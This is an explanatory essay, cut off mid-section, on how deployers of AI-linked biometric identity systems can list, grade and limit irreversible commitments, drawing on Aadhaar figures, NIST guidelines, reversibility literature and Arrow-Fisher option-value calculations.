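# Irreversible commitments in AI-linked identity systems: how deployers can weigh and limit them

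## What AI-linked identity systems are made of

An identity system is the set of records, rules and machines an organisation uses to recognise and keep track of people. For a long time, these systems relied on registers and paper cards. Over the past thirty years, governments have added biometrics, the automated recognition of people by features such as fingerprints, irises and faces. More than 130 countries use biometrics to catch duplicate registrations, according to the World Bank's *About This Primer*, the web version of a handbook for officials.

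An identity system is AI-linked when trained software helps to recognise people or make judgements about them. The software may match a face to a passport photo, check that a live person is in front of the camera, search for people who have registered twice, or score an application for fraud risk. The deployer is the government, agency, charity or company that decides to use the system. It takes on commitments with each of these uses, and some are much harder to undo than others.

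India's Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to biometrics, is the largest example. PIB's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026), a release from the Indian government's press office, reports about 1.34 billion living holders and more than 3,100 benefit schemes that rely on the number. Holders made 2.31 billion checks in November 2025, or about 77 million a day, according to Digital India's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November*. By September 2026, the chairman of the issuing authority was citing about 100 million a day and said it was preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). Nigeria had 118.4 million digital IDs by March 2025, according to Larkin and DiResta's *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems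 for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (2025). About 800 million people have no official ID of any kind, according to World Bank figures for 2025 in a presentation on the site of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

### Who someone is, whether they are unique, what they are due

Deployers build identity systems to answer three different questions, and it is easy to run them together.

A bank opening an account establishes who the applicant is by linking them to a name and a legal record. A food programme that gives each person one ration may not need names, but it does need to check uniqueness, so that nobody collects twice. A pension office decides what someone is entitled to by applying rules about age, income or contributions. An applicant who is who she says she is and is registered only once can still lose her pension because the income file is wrong.

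The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, set requirements for federal agencies and the firms that check identities for them. They cover how to establish that an applicant is a single real person and the true owner of the documents, but not how to decide whether that person is entitled to a benefit. So a vendor can meet every threshold in the guidelines without showing whether the right people will get paid.

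### One person's way through the system

Take a farm labourer of sixty who comes to a registration centre to apply for a cash benefit.

Enrolment starts with a clerk, who takes the applicant's name, date of birth and address and asks for proof, such as a birth certificate. Dunstone (2022), in *A Primer on Biometrics for ID Systems*, explains that some systems let a qualified "introducer" vouch for applicants who have no proof. The clerk then captures the applicant's fingerprints, irises and face. This step can fail, for example because manual labour wears down fingerprints and age dries the skin. In 4.5 million records from the UN refugee agency, Dunstone reports, 9 per cent of people could not supply four good fingerprints and 14 per cent could not supply two irises. A system excludes such people if it gives them no other way to enrol.

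Software next turns each image into a biometric template, a numerical code that the system uses for matching. The iris is the clearest example. *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (Daugman, 2023) describes a code of 2,048 ones and zeros. Neighbouring digits tend to agree, so the code carries only about as much information as 245 coin tosses. To compare two codes, the software calculates the share of digits that differ, which is roughly half for different eyes and far lower for two pictures of the same eye. The operator sets a cut-off (30 per cent, say) below which the software declares a match. Face matching has no comparable theory. Developers train face-matching software on large collections of labelled photographs, and Dunstone warns that a collection with too little variety can produce more errors for some groups than for others.

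Before the labourer gets anything, the system compares her templates with everyone else's to see whether she has registered before, a step called deduplication. The search returns a list of the most similar records. In one common arrangement, which Dunstone describes, the software treats scores above an upper threshold as matches and scores below a lower one as non-matches, and staff review the cases in between. NIST goes further and forbids a provider to refuse an enrolment because of a search result until a person has reviewed it, since a search can mistake twins for the same person.

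If the search finds no duplicate, the authority issues a number, a credential or both. A number is an entry in a central database. A credential is a digital statement about its holder, perhaps kept on her phone, that the issuer signs with a secret key and can cancel. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it. Authorities can also deactivate numbers. India has deactivated more than 25 million belonging to people who have died, according to PIB's *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated* (2026).

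People use their digital identity with relying parties, which are organizations such as shops, banks and benefits offices that accept the identity system's answer. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, by Woodruff, Balfanz and colleagues, opens with the example of refugees in some camps who pay for groceries by scanning an iris. Supporters of the scans point to less fraud from double registration, while refugee advocates object to a database of stable identifiers for vulnerable people. A well-designed credential can also reveal less to a relying party than a paper card would, for instance by confirming that the holder is over 18 without giving their address.

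The last step is deciding whether the labourer should receive the benefit. The office uses her number to pull together files on her income, household and past claims. Eligibility scoring is the automated assessment of such files to judge whether a person qualifies or should be investigated. It may use a fixed formula with weights that officials chose, or a model that a contractor trained on past cases. Either way, the result is usually a score and a cut-off, and the score can be no more accurate than the files. Larkin and DiResta report that when Japan joined health insurance to its national number, people found more than 7,400 numbers that pointed to the wrong health information, an error that even a perfect fingerprint match would not have caught.

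### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

The shop and the registration centre both compare templates, but for different purposes. At the shop, the labourer claims to be a particular person, and the system compares her template with that person's record. This is one-to-one matching, or verification. At the centre, the system had to compare her template with everybody's, which is one-to-many matching, or identification.

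A password either matches or doesn't, but biometric samples are never identical, so the World Bank describes matching in terms of scores and two errors that trade off against each other. A stricter threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more rightful holders. For one-to-one checks, NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons with other people and one false refusal in 100 genuine attempts. It also requires that no demographic group do more than 25% worse than the population as a whole. At the maximum allowed refusal rate, a system handling ten million genuine checks a day would wrongly refuse 100,000 of them, before any retries.

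In one-to-many matching, the number of chances for error grows with the database. Let *f* be the probability that software matches two different people in a single comparison, and *N* the number of people in the database. A new search makes *N* comparisons, so it produces *N* × *f* false matches on average. By the time all *N* people have enrolled, the system has compared every pair of them, a total of *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons. In the table, *f* is one in a billion, 100,000 times stricter than NIST's limit for one-to-one checks.

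| People enrolled | False matches per new search | Pairs of people | False matches over the whole register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 50 million | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 500 billion | 500 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 5 quadrillion | 5 million |
| 1.34 billion | 1.3 | 900 quadrillion | 900 million |

A hundred times more people means a hundred times more false matches per search and ten thousand times more in total. NIST's limit for one-to-many searches is one false alarm in 1,000. The matcher in the table just meets that limit with a million people but exceeds it a hundredfold with a hundred million. At that size, an office enrolling 50,000 people a day would have to clear about 5,000 false alarms by hand each day. Excellent results from a pilot in one district can therefore be weak evidence of how the national system will perform, so a deployer should ask vendors for error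 rates at the intended size. NIST similarly requires test data to include at least 90 per cent as many people as the real database will.

Daugman uses a stricter test, asking how large a population can get before at least one false pair is more likely than not. The answer is roughly the square root of 1.386/*f*, where *f* is the error rate. At one error in 10,000 it is 119 people, and at one in a billion it is about 37,000. These figures overstate the practical difficulty, because a government can tolerate false pairs if there are few enough for its staff to examine. But the formula also understates the difficulty by treating people as unrelated. About 1 per cent of people have an identical twin, and the face algorithms in the tests Daugman cites could not tell twins apart.

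Operators can limit false alarms by tightening the match threshold as the database grows, as *Empirical Assessment of End-to-End Iris Recognition System Capacity* (2023) recommends, but they will then miss more real duplicates. The increase can be small. In a test of one iris algorithm on 500,000 people, which NIST last updated in May 2026, cutting false alarms from one search in 100 to one in 1,000 raised the share of missed matches only from 0.51 to 0.61 per cent when both eyes were used. With a single eye, the algorithm missed 1.2 per cent even at the looser setting.

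The other remedy is to collect more biometric features from each person, such as both irises, all ten fingerprints and the face. This works because each extra feature adds independent information, and Daugman calculates that two irises would be enough to tell apart everyone on Earth. As a result, the larger the register and the stricter the demand for uniqueness, the more irreplaceable data the deployer holds.

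### Fakes, agents and proof of being a person

Generative AI has weakened the older checks by making faces, voices and documents cheap to forge. Larkin and DiResta expect governments to respond with stronger identity verification. Fraudsters also attack these systems at the point of capture. They can hold a mask or photograph up to the camera, or bypass the camera and feed synthetic video into the data stream (an injection attack). NIST (2025) lists controls against injection attacks and deepfakes among the main changes since its 2017 edition.

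The usual defence is a liveness check, in which software looks for signs that a living person is present. For remote enrolment, NIST requires that fewer than 7 in 100 attempts with a fake get past the check. That limit is lenient when an attacker can try many times, and NIST concedes that these checks do not stop every injection attack. India's authority is adding AI liveness tests for faces and fingerprints. Its chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, called the contest with fraudsters "a cat and mouse game", IANS reported.

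Software agents add a difficulty because many act for real people with their permission. Mishra expects people to hand authentication over to agents within about three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents*). Jitendra Gupta, a fintech founder on the same panel, proposed giving each agent narrow powers, so that one checking a guest into a hotel could share only an address and a photo. A website's operator then has to determine whether a person is using the agent, and whether the same person is using a thousand others.

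Personhood credentials are one proposed answer. They let a holder prove that she is a real and unique human being without revealing which one. World ID, a private scheme that enrols people by scanning their irises, offers something of this kind. These credentials protect privacy when they are used, but someone must first establish that each holder is unique. Doing that across a large population without trusted papers leads back to one-to-many matching, which depends on biometrics.

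### Biometric records, immutable ledgers and eligibility scores

Three commitments recur across these systems, and a deployer can make any of them without the others.

Biometric records are the images and templates stored when a person enrols. People can replace a leaked password with an unrelated one, but they cannot change a fingerprint after someone steals a copy, because it is a lasting feature of the body. Engineers can protect templates in ways that make the stored code replaceable, but the fingerprint itself stays the same.

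An immutable ledger is a shared record, usually a blockchain, meant to prevent anyone from altering or removing past entries. Each block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, and many parties hold copies, so a change to an old entry shows up at once. This protects against an official quietly rewriting history, but it also makes mistakes just as hard to remove. Of the seven national systems that Larkin and DiResta studied, they describe only Brazil's identity card as using blockchain. They caution that most of the seven still depend on central issuers and state-controlled storage, whatever their designers say about decentralisation. Recording a person's details on a ledger is a much more serious irreversible commitment than recording a notice that a credential is no longer valid.

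An automated eligibility score can have lasting effects, even though an official can delete it in a second or run it again with better data. By the time an official does so, an office has usually stopped a payment or opened an investigation. Another agency may also have copied the result into its own files, which the correction does not automatically update.

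## Listing the commitments and grading how hard each is to undo

A deployer needs to list all the commitments in a planned system and grade how hard each is to undo, because a ministry can replace the key that signs its credentials in a day, while a parliament may need a year to repeal an identity law. The US National Environmental Policy Act offers a precedent. It requires federal agencies to discuss the "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a project they propose. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) explains that courts insist on this discussion before agencies commit themselves. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in a 1989 case that the timing matters because officials are less willing to abandon a project they have nearly finished than one they have just begun. The Act only makes agencies gather the information, so they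 may still go ahead with the project.

### Two useful senses of "irreversible"

Taken literally, a list of irreversible commitments would include everything, because time runs one way and every loss is in some sense irreversible. In Sunstein's examples, someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and an oil project that starts five years late never supplies oil in the years it missed. Likewise, a family that goes without food aid for a month because an identity system is not ready cannot have that month again.

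Sunstein keeps two narrower senses of "irreversible". One is the loss of flexibility. Suppose a government must decide whether to let loggers clear a redwood forest before it knows how much people will value the forest in future. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it is worth paying something to wait, because logging removes a choice the government might later want. Similarly, a ministry that signs a ten-year contract for fingerprint software gives up the chance to pick a better product in year three. Economists also count money the buyer cannot get back, such as the difference between what the ministry paid for its scanners and their resale value.

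The other sense is the loss of something that has no substitute. Sunstein's examples include an extinct species and a wild river, which an artificial watercourse would not replace. Such things are not infinitely valuable, and people often trade them against other goods, but money does not make up for losing them as it does for a cancelled contract. If a refugee's iris record reaches the government she fled, no payment can make her anonymous to that government again.

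A deployer can estimate the value of the flexibility a commitment would remove and compare it with the disadvantages of waiting. If the commitment would cause a loss that nothing can replace, the deployer needs to address whether anyone may impose that loss, and on whom.

A commitment can be irreversible in either sense without being bad. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but hardly matters. People sometimes want to limit their own future choices, as they do with a constitution, and a ministry might destroy its fingerprint files so that no later government can use them. Both options in a decision can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's cases are environmental, but *Irreversibility* (2010) extends the same distinction to medicine and public health.

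### Degrees of reversibility

For most purposes the useful question is how much it would cost to go back. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system". It comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. Verbruggen uses three variables to place a case on this scale:

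- **Duration** is how long the effects last.
- **Revoking cost** is what it takes to undo the action. It changes over time, so a grade needs a date. Cancelling an identity number costs little a week into a pilot and a great deal once banks have built their records around it.
- **Substitutability** is how well something else can take the place of what is lost. The answer depends on whether people value the thing for its function or for itself. Nobody misses an old signing key if the new one works.

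Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology reversible if people can both stop its further development and use and undo its unwanted results. A system can meet one condition but not the other. For example, a ministry could stop taking fingerprints but have no way to recover those that thieves have already copied.

Undoing also comes in better and worse forms, and Bergen ranks four of them by how closely they restore the earlier state. Applied to identity systems, they look like this:

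1. **Remediation** removes the source of the problem and lets the system recover largely by itself. Credentials that expire after a year will lapse once the ministry stops renewing them.
2. **Reconstruction** also removes the source, but somebody has to rebuild what was there before, for instance by reopening offices that accept paper documents.
3. **Containment** leaves the source in place and shields people from it. After a leak, banks could stop accepting a fingerprint as sufficient proof of identity.
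4. **Compensation** pays people for harm that nobody contained.

Bergen developed this ranking for nuclear waste and concedes that institutions and ideas would need further strategies, so the ranking fits stolen data better than laws. Bergen's article on burying high-level waste, *Reversible experiments*, concludes that burial is not reversible. Burial contains the waste without eliminating it, and commitment to burial in the United States has left the alternatives undeveloped.

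The two conditions can conflict. A process called partitioning and transmutation might cut the hazardous life of nuclear waste to as little as 500 years, which would make the commitment easier to undo. But the process needs such expensive facilities that a country might find it hard to stop once it had built them. An identity system has a small version of this problem. To recall data it has shared, a ministry needs a log of who received what about whom, and that log is another sensitive record to protect.

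### Irreversible for whom

Bergen's conditions do not specify who has to be able to stop or undo. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, make this central to their definition, in which a change is always reversible or irreversible *for a certain party*, given that party's resources and values. Soil damage, for example, can be irreversible for a village that lacks the means to repair it, even if someone else could in principle do so.

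Their evidence comes from two biofuel plantations in Tanzania. Sun Biofuels, a British firm, took a 99-year lease on nearly 2,000 hectares to grow jatropha, an oilseed shrub. The company destroyed a swamp that supplied water in the dry months, and villagers who used to fetch water within half an hour had to walk up to 10 kilometres. Bioshape, a Dutch firm, acquired about 34,500 hectares elsewhere. Both companies went bankrupt. The land did not go back to the villages, because the leases had transferred it to the state and Tanzanian law has no procedure for returning it. Bioshape's investors shed their debts in a Dutch bankruptcy court and moved on to other ventures, and its foreign managers found new jobs.

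Compensation did not close the gap either. Bioshape paid 12 dollars a hectare for the whole 99 years, and the district government kept 60 per cent of it.

These are two cases, drawn mostly from published reports, and Pols and Romijn admit that their grading of the harms is partly subjective. The cases also concern land rather than data. But Pols and Romijn warn against assuming that things go back to how they were when a project ends, and that mistake is easy to make with an identity system. A charity can close its registration programme, delete its files and leave the country in a month, but a family whose records it has already passed to the police cannot get them removed from the police file.

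Harm can also make later harm harder to reverse. Pols and Romijn point out that a community that has lost money can no longer afford some costs it could once have met. A household that has missed three months of benefits may not have the bus fare to the appeals office.

Anyone who calls a commitment "reversible" or "irreversible" should define the term. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found that 74.7 per cent of the papers they analysed gave no definition, even though the terms were important to those papers. For identity systems, a workable definition is that a commitment is reversible for a party to the extent that the party can leave it and regain what it had before, by a stated date and without a greater burden than it can bear.

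A deployer can turn all this into a procedure:

1. List everything the system will capture, issue, sign, publish, copy or make compulsory. Include contracts and laws.
2. For each entry, write down who can stop it and who can undo it.
3. Choose a date, such as five years after launch. Estimate how long undoing would take from then and what would remain.
4. Grade the entry separately for each party it affects, including people who cannot or will not enrol.
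5. Mark which entries depend on each other, and grade those again as a group.

### A benefits ID for 10 million people

A hypothetical ministry plans a benefits ID for 10 million people. It will photograph everyone, scan all ten fingerprints, store the biometric templates centrally and search them for duplicates. It will give each person a number for life and a signed credential, and record the credential's issue and any cancellation next to that number on an immutable ledger. Software flags some claims as suspicious, and the ministry suspends payment while it investigates. About 200 relying parties, mostly banks, clinics and local offices, look people up and keep copies of what they receive. One vendor supplies the matching software under a ten-year contract, and a new law allows the ministry to pay only people who have the ID. Registration centres can handle 50,000 people a day, so enrolling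 everyone takes 200 working days, or about nine months.

The table shows the position five years after launch, when the ministry has changed its mind. The country is imaginary, and the times are estimates based on how each component works. A real deployer should replace these estimates with figures from its own lawyers, engineers and contracts.

| Commitment | Who can stop it | Who can undo it | How long undoing takes | What remains |
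|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and fingerprint templates | Ministry, by ending capture | Ministry for its own copies; nobody for stolen ones | Weeks to delete, with backups; never for stolen copies | The same face and fingers, which a thief can still match |
| Signing keys | Ministry, within hours | Ministry and relying parties together | A day for a new key; up to nine months to reissue credentials in person | Forgeries that offline checkers accept until they update |
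| Lifelong number | Ministry, by issuing no more | Ministry and all 200 relying parties | Two to five years | The old number in archived files |
| Ledger entries | Ministry, by writing no more | Nobody; the ministry can only add corrections | Minutes to correct; never to remove | Every original entry, in every copy |
| Eligibility flags | Ministry, by switching off the software | Caseworkers, who clear flags and pay arrears | Minutes for one flag; months to review them all | Debts, evictions, and copies in other agencies |
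| Copies held by relying parties | Ministry, for new look-ups only | Each relying party separately | Months, if they cooperate | Copies that nobody has listed |
| Vendor contract | Ministry, with notice and a penalty | Ministry and a new supplier | About 18 months | Money spent; templates in the old vendor's format |
| Law requiring the ID | Legislature | Legislature | About 12 months | Closed paper-based offices; other laws that cite the ID |

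A deployer can grade these commitments on the scale that Pols and Romijn built on Verbruggen's three variables, each scored from 1 to 3, with 3 the worst. Duration scores 1 if the effects last a few months or years, 2 if up to a generation and 3 if they may be permanent. Revoking cost scores 1 if the party can manage alone, 2 if it needs some outside help and 3 if it could not realistically afford the remedy. Substitutability scores 1 if a replacement leaves no notable loss, 2 if the party copes but is worse off and 3 if nothing suitable exists.

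The scores below assume a fairly bad outcome in which thieves have copied the templates and the software has flagged honest claimants who have no savings.

| Commitment | Ministry (duration, cost, substitutability) | Enrolled person (duration, cost, substitutability) |
|---|---|---|
| Face and fingerprint templates | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Signing keys | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Lifelong number | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 |
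| Ledger entries | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Eligibility flags | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 2 |
| Copies held by relying parties | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Vendor contract | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Law requiring the ID | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 3, 3 |

Others would score some of these cells differently, but the gap between the columns should remain in most cases. Six of the eight commitments are harder to reverse for the enrolled person than for the ministry. The exceptions are the signing keys and the vendor contract, which are also what a ministry's engineers and lawyers are most likely to worry about. Eligibility flags get the lowest possible score in the ministry's column, but they score 2, 3 and 2 for a family that lost its flat while the payments were suspended.

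Adding up the scores gives misleading totals. For the enrolled person, the lifelong number and the legal requirement both total 7, although the legislature can end the requirement with one vote and the number may stay in other organisations' archives for decades.

### Revocable credentials and reversible systems

In the 2026 *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, Woodruff and colleagues at Google offer a different way to review such a system. Reviewers go through 22 risk factors in turn, each with a safer and a riskier option. The researchers built the framework from a casebook of 37 real and fictional products, then tried it in ten product reviews.

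"Not easily revocable", one of the riskier options, means that the issuer cannot easily cancel a credential and issue a new one. Woodruff and colleagues explain that this matters more for digital credentials than for paper ones, because a clerk may notice that a card is out of date, whereas many digital checks involve no human. The benefits ID would pass this test because the ministry can cancel any credential within a day, but almost everything the table grades as hard to undo would remain.

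Revocability is thus much narrower than reversibility, and it mainly helps the issuer. If the ministry can cancel a credential easily, it can also easily cancel one by mistake. Woodruff and colleagues note that a cancellation can be revealing, since a revoked driving licence may suggest a drink-driving offence. On the ministry's ledger, a cancelled benefits credential could hint at a fraud investigation, and the hint would remain after investigators had cleared the person.

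Other factors in the framework cover more of the table. Reviewers also look for permanent records, new biometric data sets, misidentification that causes serious harm, and data that spreads to parties nobody has reason to trust. The framework addresses the law only indirectly, through a factor on consent and whether people can opt out. None of the 22 factors covers the vendor contract. That omission is reasonable in a framework about risks to users and society, and Woodruff and colleagues do not present the framework as complete. But a deployer who relied on it alone would miss one of the things most likely to keep the system in place.

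The framework is more useful for deciding whether a commitment is necessary at all, a question that grading tends to skip. Woodruff and colleagues suggest that a simple code might replace iris scans for food distribution in refugee camps, with less risk. A deployer that takes this advice can remove the commitment from its table instead of debating its score. Woodruff and colleagues also caution against launching early and fixing problems later. By the time a company withdraws a harmful product, it may already have exposed the data, and competitors may have copied the design.

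### Deletion at the source

A ministry that wipes its central database can truthfully say it has deleted every copy of people's data that it controls, but others may survive on a vendor's test server, in police files or with the relying parties.

Suppose the ministry orders all 200 relying parties to delete their copies, and each has a 99 per cent chance of doing so completely. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 200 succeed is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, which leaves an 87 per cent chance that at least one copy survives. This figure is only a guide, because many relying parties use the same software and their failures would probably cluster. Woodruff and colleagues recommend deleting biometric data almost immediately, but warn that deletion is "hard to guarantee".

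The order of deletion also matters. If the ministry deletes its disclosure log along with the templates, it loses its best record of where the other copies went. It may also destroy evidence that a wrongly suspended claimant needs for an appeal. Deletion is itself irreversible, so it belongs on the list of commitments.

### Components that hold each other in place

Grading each component separately can make a system look much easier to leave than it is. In the example, the ministry needs 18 months to replace the vendor, nine months to enrol everyone again and 12 months to get the law changed. If it could do all three at once, it would need 18 months to leave the system.

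But the new supplier's software may be unable to read the old templates. Everyone then has to enrol again once the new supplier is in place, which raises the total to 27 months. If the law also specifies fingerprints, the ministry cannot invite bids for anything else until the legislature amends it, and the total becomes 39 months. Throughout that time the ministry has to keep the old system running, because it is not allowed to pay anyone who lacks the ID. The old vendor can therefore ask for a higher price to extend the contract.

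The deployer can catch such cases by taking the entries in pairs and asking whether one could end while the other continued. If not, it should grade the two as a single commitment. More links form as more organisations come to rely on the system, so the deployer needs to check the answers again after launch.

Sometimes a small change to one component makes several others easier to undo. If the law had let the ministry pay people another way whenever the ID was unavailable, the ministry could switch off the old matcher at once and pay people on paper while the new supplier got ready. Building a replacement would still take up to 39 months, but the ministry would no longer depend on the old vendor to pay people.

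## Calculating what it is worth to wait

A ministry that has graded its commitments knows how hard its benefits ID would be to undo, but it still has to decide whether to launch now or wait until it knows more. While it waits, people go without whatever good the system would do. Arrow and Fisher, who analysed the redwood forest, published a way to compare launching now with waiting in 1974. Claude Henry published on the same problem that year, and Michael Hanemann later generalised the argument.

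### A model with two periods

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reduces the problem to two periods. In the first, the ministry either launches (*x*₁ = 1) or waits (*x*₁ = 0). In the second, a ministry that waited can still launch (*x*₂ = 1) or stay out (*x*₂ = 0). A ministry that launched in the first period has no choice left, because the launch is irreversible, so *x*₁ = 1 means that *x*₂ = 1 too. The total value is

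*u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₁, *x*₂, θ)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the net benefits in each period. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for whatever the ministry does not know at the start, such as whether thieves can get at the templates. The ministry finds out between the periods, whether or not it has launched. Economists call this independent learning. Dependent learning, which requires deploying at least part of the system, can instead be a reason to run a pilot.

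The value of waiting depends on what the ministry will be able to do afterwards.

| What a ministry that waits can do later | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is now or never | *V*ⁿ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[*u*₂(0, 0, θ)] |
| Launch or not, with no new information | *V*ᵖ(0) = *u*₁(0) + max E[*u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)] |
| Launch or not, knowing θ | *V*ˡ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[max *u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)] |

E is the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities, and max means that the ministry picks the better *x*₂. Without new information, the ministry has to average first and then pick one *x*₂ for all cases. If it knows θ, it can pick the better *x*₂ in each case, and the averaging comes afterwards.

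Launching now is worth *V*(1) = *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, 1, θ)] in every row, since nothing the ministry learns later can change what it does. Traeger then defines three quantities:

- **Net present value (NPV)** = *V*(1) − *V*ⁿ(0). This is what the ministry gains by launching now instead of never.
- **Simple option value (SOV)** = *V*ᵖ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0). This is the value of still being able to launch later, even if the ministry learns nothing.
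- **Quasi-option value (QOV)** = *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0). This is the value of being able to use what the ministry learns, given that it has waited.

A ministry that expects to learn should launch now only if *V*(1) is greater than *V*ˡ(0). Subtracting *V*ⁿ(0) from both sides turns the left-hand side into NPV. The right-hand side becomes *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0), which is QOV and SOV added together. So the rule is to launch now only if

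NPV > QOV + SOV

The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to go ahead whenever net present value (NPV) is above zero. This rule compares launching now with never launching, and few ministries face that choice.

### The benefits ID in numbers

Suppose the benefits ID would bring a net gain of $20 million in the first period, from faster payments and less fraud. (All the figures in this example are invented.) In the second period, there is an 80 per cent chance that the system works well and brings another $100 million, and a 20 per cent chance that its template store turns out to be insecure and brings a loss of $250 million. These sums include gains and losses to the people enrolled as well as to the ministry. Other countries already use the same vendor's storage, so the ministry expects to find out during the first period whether it is secure. Not launching brings zero, and a dollar counts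 the same in both periods.

- Launching now is worth 20 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 250 = 50.
- Never launching is worth 0.
- Launching in the second period with no new information is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 250 = 30.
- Waiting, and then launching only if the storage is secure, is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

NPV is therefore 50, SOV is 30 and QOV is 80 − 30 = 50. Since QOV and SOV add up to 80, which is more than the NPV, the ministry should wait.

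An official who followed the usual rule would launch, because the NPV of 50 is more than zero. One who compared NPV with QOV alone would find them equal. Traeger shows that SOV belongs in the comparison because a ministry that declines to launch today can still launch later, so it loses only the value lost through the delay.

A quicker calculation gives the same answer. By waiting, the ministry gives up 20 for certain and avoids a 20 per cent chance of losing 250, an average loss of 50. If *p* is the probability of the bad outcome, launching now is worth 120 − 350*p* and waiting is worth 100 − 100*p*. Launching is better only if 250*p* is less than 20, so *p* must be below 8 per cent. Discounting would favour launching, because the benefits the ministry forgoes by waiting come first. With *p* at 20 per cent, though, launching would be better only if the ministry valued a second-period dollar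 at less than 40 cents.

QOV can never be negative, because someone who can pick the better option in each situation does at least as well on average as someone who has to pick one option for every situation (Jensen's inequality). In the benefits ID, the best choice brings 100 if the storage is secure and 0 if it is not, an average of 80. A ministry that had to decide without knowing would launch and average 30. The QOV is the difference, 50. As Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, this holds even for a ministry that does not dislike risk and cares only about averages.

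QOV is zero if the outcome is certain either way, because there is nothing to learn. In this example it rises to about 71 when *p* is about 29 per cent. At that point a ministry with no new information would be indifferent between launching and not launching in the second period, so new information is most likely to change its decision.

All this assumes that the ministry finds out. Suppose instead that clear evidence arrives in time with probability *q*, and that otherwise the ministry learns nothing. Waiting is then worth 30 + 50*q*, which beats launching only if *q* is above 40 per cent. A ministry that says it is "waiting for more evidence" should be able to say what the evidence is, who is producing it and when it will be ready.

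It also has to act on what it learns. If a new minister will launch regardless of the evidence, waiting is worth 30, less than launching today. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*, which also uses a two-period model, similarly finds that precaution is justified more often when research is good at reducing uncertainty and when the same person decides in both periods.

### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

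Consultants and finance ministries are more likely to use a different measure. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, compared a project that a firm can postpone to a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. In Traeger's notation, their option value is

DPOV = max{*V*(1), *V*ˡ(0)} − max{*V*(1), *V*ⁿ(0)}

The value of waiting is the most the ministry can get if it is free to wait and learn, minus the most it can get if it has to decide now or never. For the benefits ID, this is 80 − 50 = 30.

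The benefits ID has a DPOV of 30 and a QOV of 50, so the two measures are not equivalent. Fisher argued that they are, reasoning that postponing is valuable only because the investor expects to learn something, and that the information is valuable only because the investor can postpone.

*The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) corrected the claim. It splits DPOV into QOV and the value of postponing when no information arrives. Traeger shows that the value of postponing equals SOV − NPV. For the benefits ID, this is 30 − 50 = −20, which represents the first-period benefits the ministry gives up by waiting. Adding it to the QOV of 50 gives the DPOV of 30.

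Fisher's proof that the two values are equal holds only if an investor who expects to learn nothing would wait anyway. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, trace the disagreement to this condition, and fault Mensink and Requate for leaving out the case in which the two values can coincide. In the benefits ID example, a ministry that expected to learn nothing would launch at a 20 per cent chance of the bad outcome, and the values differ. At 40 per cent, NPV is −20, so the ministry would stay out, and both values are 60.

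Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). The same paper works through Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth 600 and waiting to see the price is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) is the difference, 173, while the quasi-option value (QOV) is 227.

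The mix-up matters because each measure has its own decision rule. DPOV already includes the cost of postponing, so a ministry should wait whenever it is above zero. If it is zero, the usual NPV rule applies. A ministry that took a DPOV of 30 from a consultant's report, mistook it for the sum of QOV and SOV, and compared it with the NPV of 50 would launch when it should wait.

Traeger considers DPOV the simpler guide to a decision, but finds that QOV and SOV together better explain the reasons for it. A public body usually benefits from knowing those reasons. If the ministry knows that 50 of the 80 depends on learning whether the storage is secure, it also knows that the case for waiting fails if the evidence never comes.

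### A design that can be corrected

So far the ministry has had only two options, launching an irreversible system or waiting. Suppose engineers offer a version that costs 10 more to build. It stores templates in a replaceable form and keeps a way to pay people without the ID. If the storage turns out to be insecure, the ministry loses 30 in the second period instead of 250.

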